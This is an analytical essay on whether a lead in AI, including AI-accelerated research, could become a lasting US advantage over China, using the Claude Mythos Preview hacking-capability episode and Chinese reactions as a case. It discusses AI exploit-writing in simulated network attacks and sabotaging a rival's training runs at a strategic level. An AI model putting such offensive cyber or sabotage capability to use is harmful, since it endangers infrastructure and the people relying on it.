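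Scarce compute is the most serious obstacle. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting if they had chips for only a thousand experiments. Training a new model also takes months. In a summary of their paper, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up.

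That reply works best for methods that researchers can test on small models. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gain in efficiency came from changes that help far more at large scale, and an AI researcher can't confirm such a change without a lot of compute. Companies have also tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to finish sooner. Scarce compute would limit the leader's acceleration, but it would limit a follower with fewer chips even more. It therefore makes a sudden, decisive lead less likely without making it easier for China to catch up.

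Diminishing returns would help the follower more than the leader. If r fell below 1 as the easy discoveries ran out, the leader would slow down first and the follower would begin to catch up.

Leaks would also help followers catch up. The faster AI improves, the more a stolen copy of the leader's weights is worth. Secrecy would make catching up harder, and a leader in the middle of an intelligence explosion might value faster research more than the sales it would lose by keeping its best models to itself.

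### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The most detailed published evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

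Research as a whole has sped up much less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. The two estimates are compatible. Suppose that AI makes half of a project's work four times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The project then takes

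0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625

of its former time, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been under 1 percent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. One Claude model studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and another graded how automated that work was. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

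The exact percentage deserves little weight because Anthropic used a model to grade its own use of that model, which isn't an independent assessment. The rise since February is more informative, as long as Anthropic graded both months the same way.

Anthropic repeatedly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These results support Eth and Davidson's reply about experiments, though code that a company has already optimized for its largest training runs probably has less room for improvement.

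In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23 percent. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next seems harder for AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models for a better next step. In 64 percent of cases, another Claude model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had gone wrong.

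On this evidence, AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but probably by less than a factor of two. If an American company progressed 1.5 times as fast for a year while a Chinese rival's pace stayed the same, the American lead would grow by six months of progress at the old rate, which would about double it. But the rival would probably speed up too, because Chinese developers also use AI. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* notes that many programmers in China are fans of Claude Code, although Anthropic doesn't officially offer its models there.

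### From capability to military power

Alvin Graylin argues that a rival could catch up before the leading country had put its AI to military use. But the rival would then have to put its own AI to military use too, so the leader's forces could still be first. More exactly,

military lead = lag between models + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

If both countries need two years to field a weapon, the country whose AI is six months ahead will field it six months earlier. If the follower needs only 18 months, the military lead disappears. The PLA's many small AI purchases, with deadlines of three to six months, suggest that it is trying to adopt AI quickly, but they don't show that it could field a new missile any faster than the United States.

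Slow deployment still helps the follower by giving it more time to notice what is coming, steal the design or find a countermeasure. Production can also use up much of the lead. Suppose the leader's AI designs a far better missile interceptor and the leader's factories can make 100 a month. After six months the leader would have 600, which may be too few against a rival with thousands of missiles. AI could eventually speed up the factories too, but someone would first have to build and install the new machines. A follower with more factories, as China might have, could also start later and overtake the leader in numbers.

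In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" as the first problem. Their example is an AGI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computer systems that its owner could disable the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. The example is well chosen because a software attack needs no factory and so avoids the usual delays. Mitre and Predd also write that wonder weapons have been rare, and that how well institutions adopt a technology has usually mattered more than who invented it.

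Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to dominance over a country such as China. The country leading in AI would have to destroy or disable nearly all of them at once. If a country had 300 nuclear weapons on separate launchers, and an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 5 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the attacker would need a failure rate of about one in 2,850.

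The calculation treats each launcher separately, and an attack on the command network might disable many at once. But such an attack might also fail completely, and the attacker couldn't rehearse it on the real network without risking discovery. AI can search sensor data for a submarine better than people can, but it can't find one the sensors never picked up. A government would have to trust its AI's prediction that the attack would work, and it could lose several cities if the prediction was wrong. A lead of months would be very unlikely to overcome these obstacles, unless AI advanced enough in those months to change what sensors and missile defenses could do.

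Nuclear deterrence doesn't protect a country from everything, though, because few governments would start a nuclear war over stolen secrets or a long power cut. The leading country could use a short lead to create a longer one, for instance by sabotaging a rival's data centers or corrupting its training runs. This is probably the most plausible way for a lead of months to become lasting without a war. But the rival could attempt sabotage too, and it wouldn't need equally good AI to cut a cable or bribe an employee.

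### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest real case so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

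Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two abilities an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between three and 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because earlier models were already good at that. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

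A model seven months ahead of the trend can have a smaller lead over some rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was two or three months ahead of the trend. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three.

That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Glasswing's members received succeeded six times in ten when AISI tested it, compared with three times in ten for GPT-5.5. The Glasswing version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. But by late July, according to UK AISI and CAISI, the best publicly released American models were completing the first attack six and seven times in ten, so Anthropic's exclusive lead on that test had lasted less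 than four months.

Chinese models took longer. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that researchers found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, as good as Mythos at finding bugs in some scenarios. This fits Epoch's view that finding bugs was the smaller part of Mythos Preview's advantage. In July, even Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3 was far behind at writing exploits.

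In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculates that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that lag stayed constant, counting from April 2026, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview by early November. But AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat such a large jump.

A Chinese open-weight model that capable would also be available to criminals. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits in the institutes' tests. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

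### How China reacted to Mythos

Chinese experts responded as if a lead of a few months could be harmful. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports his complaint that American organizations could scan Chinese systems for flaws with a model that China wasn't even allowed to see. He wanted a Chinese equivalent to provide "reciprocal strategic deterrence". The same day, he presented a tool that he called China's version of Mythos.

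According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability. His company tried to compensate by combining them with its security experts' knowledge, databases of known flaws and automated tools. It said the system had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3 percent. Reuters couldn't verify the claims, and Zhou was promoting a product. Still, his approach is reasonable for a follower, because good tools can make up for part of a gap between models.

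Li Yan (2026) wrote in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that models like Mythos let technological leaders enjoy a "near-monopolistic form of digital sovereignty". Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. The statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can monopolize a lead in AI. Li used it to argue that China needs technology under its own control, and did not say that the monopoly would last.

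Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that threatened China's critical infrastructure. Other officials worried privately that the United States would use Mythos as an offensive weapon, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. These officials were also drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first.

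Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, challenged the theory of fast following most directly, in a piece that ChinaTalk translated. It called the belief that Chinese companies would soon catch up an "illusory assumption" from a period when American companies sold their best models to everyone. If the American companies stopped, followers could no longer distill those models or even find out how the models solved problems.

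Founder Park was right about how much followers depend on access, but Anthropic didn't withhold this level of ability for long. It released Fable 5 two months later, with safeguards against hacking, though the US government had Anthropic cut off foreign users for a few weeks. Companies that need revenue to pay for their chips will find it hard to keep their best models private for years unless a government pays them to.

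These reactions resemble the warning in *PLA Daily* about a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI. The experts feared what the United States could do before China caught up. Zhou's demand for deterrence makes sense only if he thought China could catch up. He could therefore agree that leads are short and still consider this one dangerous.

### What the lead in hacking was worth

The known benefits went mostly to defenders. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in its first weeks, so many that repairing them became the bottleneck. At 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Part of the increase probably came from spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws.

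Analysts at the consultancy IDC in China feared that exclusion from Glasswing would leave Chinese systems exposed for longer, because Chinese companies would learn of flaws later and have to develop their own fixes. That is a real disadvantage for software made only for China. For the open-source programs that both countries use, Chinese companies can install the same fixes once they are public. Attackers can study the fixes too, so companies that are slow to install them are at greater risk than before.

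No public evidence shows that anyone used Mythos to attack China, and Chen didn't claim it. Martin also found that reports of flaws had reached record levels by September without a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. This evidence counts against the idea that such a model immediately transforms the balance of power. It can't rule out a secret advantage, because a government that had used the model to plant hidden access in Chinese networks would keep quiet about it.

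The United States also had trouble turning Anthropic's lead into a national one. Li Yan writes that the American government was among the trusted users of Mythos, but The Next Web reports that by August the government had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools and the company was fighting the ban in court. Anthropic had chosen to use the head start from Mythos for repairs, but a government that controlled such a model could have used the same months to attack.
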